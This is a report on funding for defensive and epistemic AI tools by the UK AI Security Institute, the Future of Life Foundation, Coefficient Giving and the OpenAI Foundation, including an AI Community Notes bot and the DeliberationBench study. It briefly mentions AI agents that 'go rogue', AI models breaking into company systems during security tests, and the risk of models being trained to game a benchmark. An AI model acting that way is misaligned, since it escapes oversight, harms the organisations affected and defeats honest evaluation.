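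OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the £27 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The total therefore overstates how much the British government chose to spend on alignment, and the institute has not published its own share. However, the institute ran the scheme and could have invited the same partners to support defensive tools.

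### The second round

When the institute announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. Its website still said so in March. By August, the institute said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It said it expected to run further academic grant programs, but gave no dates, subjects or amounts.

The institute gave no reason for the change. Most likely, the first round had used up the money. If over £27 million went to the first 60 or so projects, a second round would have needed new contributions from the government or its partners. The institute may also have wanted a different kind of scheme, as its mention of academic programs suggests, or it may have been waiting for the autumn Budget.

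That Budget makes a loss of interest less likely. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026. The money could pay for grants, but also for staff, computing and tests of new models. The Budget also included a £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund, which is part of a national cyber defense plan and does not renew the institute's own Challenge Fund.

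The institute does not appear to have announced a successor to any of its three schemes. However, it nearly doubled the first alignment round before it postponed the second.

### How much the remit explains

The institute's known awards total at most about £31 million, and the Alignment Project accounts for at least 87% of that. The one clear defensive tool received no more than £200,000, less than 1% of the total. Even if the Challenge Fund had spent its whole £5 million on defensive uses, which is very unlikely given its priorities, those uses would have received about 15% of the total.

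The AI Security Institute describes its work as understanding the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. An organization with that job will naturally spend more on making AI safe than on using AI to catch hackers or detect viruses. Its partners in the Alignment Project also gave their money for alignment, so the institute could hardly have spent it on something else.

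This reply is right about most of the money, but it does not fully explain the Systemic Safety Grants. The government said in 2024 that it had designed them to broaden the institute's remit, and the institute explicitly included defensive uses of AI in their scope. The institute could therefore have funded more than one defensive tool, given good proposals, and could have run the later phases, where such tools would have fitted best.

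The remit matters more for judging the government as a whole, because other public bodies pay for defensive AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program is one of them. The October Budget added much larger sums:

| Promise in the October 2026 Budget | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biological defense |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing AI models and research on their risks |
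| National vulnerability center | £70m | Understanding and reducing the country's exposure to cyberattacks |
| Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | AI agents for cyber defense |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to AI agents that go rogue |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the biosecurity initiative as part of a package to protect public services and businesses from new threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. That is almost four times what the Alignment Project awarded.

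These sums are recent commitments, and some may pay for buildings and staff over several years, so they can't be compared directly with research grants. They still show that the government was willing to spend heavily on defensive AI while its AI Security Institute spent almost nothing on it. The institute's grants are therefore decent evidence that it ranks alignment above systemic risks, but they don't reliably show that Britain ranks AI safety research above defensive uses of AI.

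## The Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning

Only one of the AI Security Institute's first 20 grants funded a defensive tool, and that tool was epistemic. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a nonprofit that helps start new organizations, devoted a whole fellowship to epistemic and coordination tools. It ran for 12 weeks, from July 14 to October 3, 2025, and offered each fellow $25,000 to $50,000. Fellows developed their own pilot projects, with advice from experts and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

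*Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation's (FLF) call for applications, describes the program as "somewhere between a research fellowship and a startup incubator". Fellows would explore possible uses of AI, build prototypes, and present their work to potential funders, including FLF. In some cases FLF would keep supporting them afterwards or help them start an organization. FLF's job listing, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers, from any country, to apply.

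### The case for better reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) says the fellowship "could be decisive in averting existential risk", which usually means the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It argues that AI may change the world so fast that leaders lose track of events, misread them, or fail to agree on steps they all need to take. Any of these failures could lead to a sudden or gradual catastrophe. AI tools might help people follow events, make decisions they would still defend later, and act together. FLF hopes such tools would calm competitive races and stop small cliques from exploiting less organized groups.

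This argument is appealing partly because it applies whether AI progress is slow or sudden. But better information helps only when leaders are making a mistake. Suppose two companies both know that their race is dangerous, but each expects to lose if it slows down alone. A more accurate forecast would not stop either of them. They would need coordination tools to reach an agreement and verification tools to check that the other side is keeping it. FLF makes a single case for epistemic and coordination tools, although they address different causes of disaster.

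Coordination tools could help a clique, as Forethought warned, or protect others from it, depending on who gets good ones first. Leaders also have to trust a tool before it can improve their decisions, and earning that trust may be harder than building the tool.

FLF also said that many people had not yet had the space to take these possibilities seriously. This is a good reason to start with a fellowship, because a call for finished proposals attracts few applicants in a field where hardly anyone has worked.

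### What the stipends cost

The fellowship reportedly had 30 fellows and more than 25 projects. FLF published its announcement and job listing before it chose anyone, so neither confirms these numbers. Stipends for 30 fellows would total between $750,000 and $1.5 million, excluding the office, FLF's staff and any support after October. Even the higher figure is less than the $2 million that DARPA paid each semifinal winner in its AI Cyber Challenge.

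The stipends average about $29,000–58,000 per project across 26 projects. There were almost as many projects as fellows, so most fellows must have worked alone or on several projects at once. The pay was equivalent to about $108,000–217,000 a year. At the lower end, an experienced software engineer in the Bay Area would probably have taken a pay cut, so some fellows may have joined because they already cared about the subject.

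Two projects, one on fact-checking and one on deliberation, show how different the work could be.

### A bot that writes fact-checks

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

The ranking algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give note n as μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n. μ is the average rating, and i_u is how generous the user tends to be. The product f_u·f_n is the part of the rating that comes from the user and the note having similar or opposed viewpoints, which in practice are mostly political. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score. A note that only one political camp likes gets a high f_n but a low i_n, and stays hidden.

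X began letting AI write notes in 2025, while leaving the ratings to people. Nathan Young, a fellow who writes online as nathanpmyoung, in *World's First AI Community Note*, describes a bot that he built with a lead developer. It worked as follows:

- X sent the bot a post after enough users had asked for a note on it.
- Perplexity, an AI search service, looked for relevant articles and summarized them with citations.
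- Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, drafted a note or decided that none was needed.
- The bot opened the web page that the note cited and checked that it supported the note, because language models often invent links.
- A last set of filters removed notes on sarcastic posts, notes on trivial errors, and notes claiming that something had not happened.

The last filter addressed the model's persistent tendency to deny that events had taken place after seeing only a few search results. In the instructions to the model, Young used the example of a rumor that President Trump had died. Young gave a note calling the rumor false as a bad example, and one stating only that Reuters reported him golfing on a particular date as a good example.

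Young's full claim is a little narrower than the title of his post. He says his bot was one of the first AI note writers and wrote the first AI note that the public approved, and that a lead engineer at X credited it with this. The timing fits, since X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, during the fellowship, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

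People saw the bot's notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks. That number depends heavily on how popular the posts were, so it is weak evidence of the notes' quality. Young called the bot "mediocre" and was still working on better filters.

### Do AI-written notes work?

The best test comes from a different bot with a similar design, which Li and Bakker ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026 (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026). They used 108,169 ratings from ordinary Community Notes users to compare the bot's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

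Politically neutral users rated the bot's notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and left-leaning users did almost the same. Right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher. The averages support Li and Bakker's conclusion that the bot's notes did better across the political spectrum, but the advantage on the right was tiny. The bot's sources may partly explain these results. It cited Reuters and the BBC about four times as often as human writers, who most often cited X itself, in about 19% of their notes.

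Only 13% of the bot's notes reached the public, compared with 18% of human notes, at least partly because of timing. X showed the bot a post only after users had flagged it, so where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first and collected more ratings. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The bot's notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones, 0.21 to 0.18, but the difference in how many would have reached the public was not statistically significant.

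The bot's most distinctive weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction. Critical raters called notes unnecessary 37% of the time for the bot and 26% for human writers. The bot's unnecessary notes often took a joke or an opinion literally, a problem Young had tried to address with his sarcasm filter.

### X builds its own

X's Community Notes team has since built a much larger AI writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on that team, report that in June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that users rated helpful enough to show. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI accounts had written half of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Some of these accounts were probably X's own, since its writer uses several.

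Outside developers can still compete, but X lets a bot submit many notes only if it has a high hit rate, which is the share of its notes that users rate helpful minus the share they rate unhelpful. A bot with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Human writers' hit rates average about 1.4%. Of 65 accounts that started the admission process, 32 submitted notes for rating and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted. The totals don't show whether Young's bot is among these accounts.

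Young had hoped to raise money for an organization that would improve the bot and take the Community Notes algorithm to other platforms. X now does much of the improvement work itself and gives away the software. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems, so a nonprofit has less left to do on other platforms.

Young doubts he would have built the bot without money from FLF and, separately, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. His account is unusually direct evidence that funding changed what somebody did, but much weaker evidence that it changed what happened on X, since the company was able to build its own AI note writer and had reason to. At most, the grants probably brought good AI notes forward by some months. Forethought expected this pattern where a company has its own reasons to build a tool.

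### Testing how chatbots change minds

The second project studies deliberation rather than helping people deliberate. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether chatbots change people's political views in a healthy way. Researchers can easily measure how far a chatbot moves opinion, but they have trouble agreeing on which changes are good.

They propose comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. People who disagree about taxes may still accept that this is a fair way to change one's mind about them. If a chatbot moves opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll, that is some evidence that its influence is benign.

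Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about voting, energy, taxes and benefits. The team then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one a topic and one of six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, while a control group chatted with it about travel. An early figure for the project was about 1,000 Americans, so the team probably expanded the study.

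The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls. This link was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and absent in the control group. The p-values suggest that a link probably exists but don't measure its strength. The six models had very similar effects.

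However, the chatbot conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged, whereas the polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out, but the difference from the control group was not significant, so this could have been chance. Real polls may narrow the gap because they include citizens from the other side, who are absent from a chatbot conversation.

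Hewitt and colleagues see the results as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. That seems a little generous, because one of the main attractions of deliberative polls was missing. They also warn that a chatbot could reach the same opinions in a different way, and they warn developers not to train models to score well on the test.

The team published its data and code, and suggests using the method to monitor new models. The polls cost nothing to reuse, but testing each new model requires a new group of paid participants, so regular monitoring would require steady funding. The study already had three sources of funding: FLF, a grant from the Institute for Humane Studies, and a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute and the FIRE foundation.

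### What FLF chose

FLF chose the field and decided to pay for people's time before it saw any applications. Both decisions show real interest. FLF opened the fellowship more than six months before IFP added its "adapting institutions" area.

The fellowship is much weaker evidence of which tools FLF prefers, because all the stipends fell within the same range. The program's name is also an unreliable guide to the fellows' work. Young's bot is plainly an epistemic tool, but *DeliberationBench* is closer to AI safety research, because its success would make chatbots themselves safer to talk to. FLF also asked for coordination tools, and neither project is one. Two projects out of more than 25 are too few to show whether fellows avoided negotiation.

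FLF's choices after the fellowship would reveal more about its priorities, because by then it would know what each fellow had built and could decide whom to keep supporting. It had promised continued support only "in some cases", which implies that it would select among the fellows. Its announcement did not promise a second cohort, so stopping after one would not by itself mean that FLF had lost interest. In a request for proposals, such as Coefficient Giving's call for forecasting and reasoning tools, applicants name a project before the funder decides, so the funder's decision is closer to a choice between tools.

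## Coefficient Giving's call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools

Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder and adviser that changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name better reflected its work with many donors, though most of its money still comes from one donor, Good Ventures. By December it was inviting proposals for AI tools that forecast events or help people reason, and planned to award $8–10 million. By the end of March 2026 it had closed the fund that ran the call.

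Coefficient Giving describes the Forecasting Fund as having supported forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions, especially about AI and biotechnology. A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the fund's grants at $15.9 million in 2025. If that figure is right, the call would have awarded at least half as much as the fund granted that year. Coefficient Giving expected the team to spend most of its grantmaking time on the call until the end of January.

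### What the funder wanted

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had two parts. The first, AI for forecasting, was about questions that statistics alone cannot settle, such as the risk of a nuclear war. Weather forecasts and financial trading models mostly fell outside it, because they rely on large sets of structured data. The funder's examples included:

- AI forecasters that answer the kinds of question people post on public forecasting sites.
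- Model builders that turn a written explanation into a quantitative model, so that others can inspect its assumptions.
- Scenario tools that describe possible futures in detail and might run them as war games.
- Question tools that write new questions for training AI forecasters, or break a vague question into parts that somebody can measure.
- Explanation tools that set out the reasoning behind a forecast for the person who has to act on it.

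The second part, AI for sound reasoning, covered research and tools. Researchers could test whether models make truthful claims, represent their own limits accurately, and answer consistently when a user rewords a question. Developers could build fact-checkers, "fact-tracers" that trace a claim back to its original source, argument analyzers, and arbitrators that help opponents understand each other. One suggested arbitrator would read a debate and propose bets for the two sides to make.

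The tools in both parts are epistemic tools, and the arbitrators are close to being coordination tools. But research on why a model flatters its users is AI safety research, because it aims to make the model itself more reliable. Even if Coefficient Giving had awarded the full $8–10 million, some of it would probably not have gone to defensive uses.

### Why it was surer about forecasting

Coefficient Giving was more confident about its vision for forecasting and expected to fund more projects there, though it said this might change. It did not explain why, but its description of the field suggests two reasons.

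Anyone can score a forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term and can make the first one zero by reporting q, so honesty is the best strategy. Sound reasoning has no single score like this. For example, a model may be perfectly consistent and still wrong.

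The other reason was that AI forecasters were improving predictably. Models about as capable as GPT-4o already matched average human forecasters in several studies, and accuracy rose with the computing power used in training. Coefficient Giving thought leading models might equal superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, before 2030.

An accurate forecast can still be of little use. Coefficient Giving gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which doesn't help most people decide what to do. It preferred conditional forecasts, such as what emissions would be under a particular carbon tax. Small gains in accuracy may matter even less. By the formula above, a forecaster who says 65% when the true chance is 63% loses only 0.0004 points on average. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, another funder of forecasting, commented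 on the essay that he knew of no consequential institution that could usefully act differently on 65% than on 63%.

### The terms and the closure

Coefficient Giving expected a typical grant to be $100,000 to $1 million for a project of six months to two years, so its budget would have covered 8 to 100 projects. It planned to judge proposals mainly on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. Companies and individuals could apply but had to meet a higher standard than nonprofits.

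The call was due to stay open until at least January 30, 2026. Coefficient Giving accepted proposals until February 6 and announced the next day that it had stopped, without ruling out reopening. On February 25, it said it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. The fund became inactive on March 30.

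Neither the call's page nor the fund's page gives the number of applications, the number of awards or the total awarded, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. The $8–10 million was a plan, which the funder later cut by an unknown amount. The cut is little evidence of the proposals' quality, because Coefficient Giving announced it together with the closure, less than three weeks after the last proposals arrived.

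### What grew in the meantime

Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the announcement and the closure, that the organization had directed more than $1 billion in 2025 and that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. The letter does not mention the Forecasting Fund.

The AI and biosecurity figures below are commitments reported in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by its president, Emily Oehlsen. The forecasting figure comes from the commenter.

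| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | On track for over $1bn |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |
| Forecasting Fund | – | $15.9m | Closed March 30 |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the areas in the first row, at least 35 times what it had planned for the forecasting call. Much of the biosecurity team's plan relies on protective equipment, safer buildings and medical countermeasures, so the growth in biosecurity is not necessarily growth in defensive AI.

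The funder treated safety research differently. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited technical work on the risk that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. Berger's letter credits that call with helping the technical safety team give $157 million in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total of $46 million. The team made over 200 grants that year, so the average was under $800,000, within the range the Forecasting Fund had offered. Coefficient Giving also simplified its approval process for the safety call so the team could move faster.

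Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline of January 25, 2026, almost the same as the forecasting call's. According to an AI-generated summary on an effective altruism website, it typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with possible renewal. The summary gives no total, so the two budgets can't be compared. But governance clearly remained a priority, because Coefficient Giving later hired Caleb Watney, who had proposed X-Labs at IFP, to oversee its public policy work, including AI.

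A later call offered $10–30 million for work on health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, which seeks founders for ambitious AI safety organizations. A call for groups that help people into high-impact careers had the opposite outcome to the forecasting call. Coefficient Giving reported that the number and quality of applications surprised its staff, who awarded about $13 million to 28 organizations, far more than they had planned.

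### What forecasters thought

The essay was the sharpest attack on forecasting grants. Its author, who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and argued that they had little to show for it. Funders of hen welfare campaigns could point to hundreds of millions of birds out of cages, but he knew of no clear case in which a forecast had led to a better decision. The $100 million figure is uncertain, because a commenter from the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, denied that it had received the millions the essay attributed to it, and the author promised a correction.

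The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received large grants for this work, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He said the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but that he could share few details. Coefficient Giving had commissioned research from the institute to guide its grants. He conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I've long had for it".

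This defense is hard to assess because outsiders can't see the best evidence for it. But the essay's standard is also demanding. Research that slightly informs many decisions will rarely produce results as easy to count as hens, and the chief executive reasonably compared his institute to a think tank. Another commenter objected that the defense had almost no content apart from its arguments about AI. He argued that this forecasting research should therefore compete for money with other AI safety work, which would mean meeting a higher standard. The chief executive largely accepted the comparison with AI safety work.

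Coefficient Giving has now arranged its grants in much this way. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on AI risks. One commenter welcomed this because forecasting proposals would presumably have to meet the other funds' criteria. The essay's author was glad to see Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund close, but still expected it to give at least $5 million a year to forecasting. A forecaster at the Swift Centre complained instead that Coefficient Giving had favored established organizations over smaller, more inventive projects.

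### Why the fund closed

Coefficient Giving's public updates on the call and the fund do not explain the closure. A shortage of money is very unlikely, given the budgets elsewhere. That leaves three obvious explanations: AI companies would build the tools anyway, forecasting had disappointed, or epistemic tools had become a lower priority.

ARIA gave the first explanation openly when it canceled its £18 million machine learning phase. Coefficient Giving already held a similar view of AI companies before it opened its call. It told applicants that companies would probably make their models invent fewer facts without donors' help, and it asked for work that companies might neglect, such as measuring flattery, which companies have some reason to tolerate because users like it. The expectation that companies would build many useful tools therefore helped shape the call, and can't by itself explain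 why the fund closed.

The forecasting half was more vulnerable to this problem. If general models were going to match superforecasters without special training, a grant for an AI forecaster might make one available only slightly sooner. Berger wrote in March that AI progress seemed to have sped up in recent months, which would have strengthened that concern, though he did not connect the speedup to the fund. The concern applies much less to tools that help officials choose the right questions.

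Berger's comments about forecasters give some support to the second explanation. He noted that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts had predicted. The institute's chief executive was also disappointed by their accuracy on AI. But Berger was writing about predictions of AI progress, and did not say that the fund's grants had failed. The essay appeared after the fund had closed, so it can't have caused the decision, although its author had held similar views for years.

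The funder's own words best support the third explanation, but only for forecasting as a field with its own budget. Coefficient Giving closed the program while most of its budgets were growing and kept only the "key" grants, which shows that it had given the program a lower priority. It is less clear whether epistemic tools in general lost priority. The sound-reasoning half of the call ended because it belonged to the same fund, and Coefficient Giving never commented on it separately. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a university's listing from March 19, still included "AI for epistemics" and forecasting among the subjects of a rolling call for courses, fellowships and events. Oehlsen also reported a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The grant funds research rather than an AI tool, but it shows that the funder still wanted better information about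 where AI was heading.

Staff time probably mattered too. Berger called grantmaker time scarce, and Oehlsen wrote in September that it was the main limit on the organization's impact. Other funders are also short of grantmakers and compete for the same people. Jacob Trefethen, for example, left Coefficient Giving for the OpenAI Foundation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the funder's AI teams, describes dozens of donors hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars through a tiny number of advisers. A call that takes up most of a team's time to award $8–10 million therefore uses a lot of scarce staff time for the amount awarded, since the Epoch AI renewal alone moved about seven times as much money.

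If this was the reason, Coefficient Giving may have thought the forecasting proposals were worth the money but not the time. Oehlsen did say she expected to keep rejecting even good proposals to concentrate on the most important bets. Her remark was about AI safety and biosecurity and came six months after the fund closed, so it is only indirect evidence. But it is consistent with a funder that still saw some value in forecasting tools and ranked them below AI safety research.

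## The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program

The OpenAI Foundation, one of the richest charities in the world, uses "AI resilience" to mean funding against harms from more capable AI. It has promised a combined $25 billion to resilience and medical research, and has only just begun to spend on this scale. By December 2026, the only resilience award with both a named recipient and a public amount appears to have been $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit, for detecting outbreaks.

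### A charity that controls an AI company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses then fell from $51 million to $3.3 million in a year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganization that turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26% stake in the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. An agreement with regulators left the foundation's board in control of the business despite its minority stake.

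The stake has since grown in value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts it at $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. In September 2026, with OpenAI considering a stock market listing at around $1 trillion, Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* estimated it at $250 billion. Either figure would cover the $25 billion several times over, but it is the value of shares in one company, not cash, so most of the foundation's wealth would halve if OpenAI's value did.

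The foundation had little experience making grants. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, and about a quarter of that went to two AI safety grants, $1 million to a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, nearly all of it to community groups. Its resilience program therefore has almost no track record before 2026.

### Two promises that overlap

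The OpenAI Foundation made its $25 billion commitment in October 2025, without a deadline. Its home page still describes this as an initial commitment "across two programs", AI resilience and what is now called life sciences and curing diseases, but does not list an amount for each.

The second promise came in March 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs. He did not assign a share to resilience either, so the foundation could keep both promises while spending very little on it.

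Adding the two sums would count some money twice, because Taylor said the $1 billion included early payments toward the $25 billion. The $1 billion also covers work on jobs and communities, which falls outside the larger commitment. Even if all of it counted, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion at $1 billion a year.

The foundation seems to have met the smaller target early. In December 2026, TMTPost's Chinese news item *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions. These commitments are probably awards in the sense used here, because the foundation had approved them. TMTPost attributes the figures to a tax filing, but that filing covers 2025, so it can't be their source, and they may have come from a spokesperson instead. The figures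 do not show how much went to resilience.

### From three priorities to four

In March, Taylor listed three initial areas for the resilience program. The first was the effect of AI on children and young people, where the foundation wanted research and safeguards. The second was biosecurity, covering natural outbreaks and those caused with the help of AI. The third was model safety, including independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research.

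Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the foundation to run the program. In early June, he set out a longer case for it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He compared AI with fire and electricity, which became safe only after people built fire departments, circuit breakers, electrical codes and independent testing bodies. He wrote that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still considers alignment critical, but now sees it as one part of the problem.

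Zaremba lists four areas: biological resilience, cyber-resilience, model safety and young people. Cyber-resilience is new, and young people have moved from first place to last. The order is weak evidence of priority, but adding cyber-resilience changes what the foundation says it will fund.

Zaremba did not explain why cybersecurity had been missing in March. He argued that better AI helps attackers and defenders alike, much as ARIA had a month earlier. Because large companies can pay for their own protection, he expected to spend heavily on important organizations with less money, which would struggle to adopt AI-based defenses in time. This applies Wu and Dworkin's "but for" reasoning to the choice of whom to protect. The foundation has not said whether it would buy these organizations software, pay for staff, or fund repairs to the open-source code they all use.

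Only part of this agenda is defensive AI:

- Cyber-resilience is cyber defense, at least where AI does the work.
- Biological resilience is partly biological defense by AI, but also includes equipment that has nothing to do with AI.
- Model safety is safety research on AI. Zaremba also wants public infrastructure to verify that companies deploy models safely, which comes close to verification.
- The work on young people begins with research into how AI affects them. It fits none of the six classes unless it leads to safer models.

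Neither list includes epistemic or coordination tools. Zaremba said the program would expand to other areas, so their absence doesn't mean the Foundation has refused to fund them.

It is also unclear whether the program includes work on the economic effects of AI. Zaremba described these effects as part of the broader resilience agenda, but the foundation runs that work separately. In May it promised $250 million for the work, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, which relays a Reuters report. One could count that sum as resilience funding, but almost none of it would pay for defensive AI.

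The foundation states its interest in defensive AI most directly in a job advertisement. *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes a team within the resilience program, led by Lennart Heim, that will obtain AI models and computing power for grantees. The team's "core hypothesis" is that increasingly capable AI can help with the problems it creates. Its staff will study which problems AI can help with first, and whether giving a grantee access to AI does more good than giving it cash. If much of the support comes in this form, dollar totals will become a poor measure of the program, because the value of donated AI use depends on whose prices are used to calculate it.

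### What "pathogen-agnostic" defense means

Zaremba wants to prioritize "pathogen-agnostic" biosecurity, meaning defenses that work without anyone knowing in advance which germ they will face. A good mask qualifies, unlike a vaccine against one strain of flu, because it filters a new virus about as well as an old one. He argues that AI could help attackers create a wide range of threats, so defenses against a few familiar diseases would leave too many gaps.

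He divides the work into three stages:

- **Prevention** makes it harder for malicious people to get the expertise, equipment and materials they would need.
- **Detection** identifies new outbreaks early and tracks them.
- **Defense** limits the harm once an outbreak has begun. It includes protective equipment, systems that clean indoor air, and medical countermeasures such as drugs and vaccines.

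Some of these measures are easier to make pathogen-agnostic than others. Air cleaning works against almost any germ that spreads through the air, but not against germs that spread in other ways. Most drugs and vaccines target particular germs, so a pathogen-agnostic countermeasure would have to be unusually broad or quick to adapt. Only some prevention is pathogen-agnostic. For example, a company that screens DNA orders against a list of known dangers may miss a new one.

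AI matters most in detection and screening. Ordinary laboratory tests look for a germ chosen in advance, while metagenomic sequencing, the method in IFP's plan for detecting pathogens, reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software then searches the results for anything suspicious. Masks and air filters need no AI. As with Coefficient Giving's biosecurity budget, funding in this area could grow with almost no change in spending on defensive AI.

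### What the foundation has awarded

In June, Zaremba wrote that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants and would share them publicly soon. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) described the grants as already launched. At that point the money was more than a commitment but not yet awarded, and the foundation had named no recipients.

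The resilience grants were slow to become public. In early November, none of the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced any, although several announced grants for health, cities and community groups.

The exception is SecureBio, which announced its own $17.2 million grant. The money will expand its monitoring for outbreaks and shorten the time it takes to get results, making it more likely to detect a germ before it spreads widely. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* argues that the world needs defenses that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. It notes that AI models have already broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Because models' abilities in cybersecurity and biology tend to grow together, SecureBio expects similar advances in biology could come quickly.

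This work is biological defense and closely fits the foundation's stated priority. It is less clear how the money will be divided between AI and the collection and processing of samples. The grant grew out of talks that began while Zaremba still worked for the company. The foundation does not appear to have held an open call for resilience projects, so there is no pool of applicants from which to calculate a success rate.

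The table compares the foundation's promises with the awards it or its grantees have announced.

| Program | Promised | Awards announced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and AI resilience together | $25 billion, no deadline or split | Included in the separate rows below |
| All programs, March 2026 to March 2027 | At least $1 billion | $1 billion approved and hundreds of millions paid, according to TMTPost |
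| AI resilience | No separate total; over $130 million being finalized in June | $17.2 million to SecureBio |
| Life sciences and health | No separate total | About $325 million |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | First projects expected in late 2026 |
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 | $50 million | $50 million |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | $50 million |

The health figure combines three announcements. Zaremba reported $100 million in initial grants for diseases such as Alzheimer's. In August the foundation gave the Common Health Coalition $100 million to improve access to hepatitis C treatment, a grant Entrevue described as the foundation's largest so far. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. One of those grants, for $500,000, supports an idea from *The Launch Sequence*. According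 to Entrevue, it pays the nonprofit 1Day Sooner to acquire the regulatory archives of failed biotech companies, much as *Biotech's Lost Archive* proposed.

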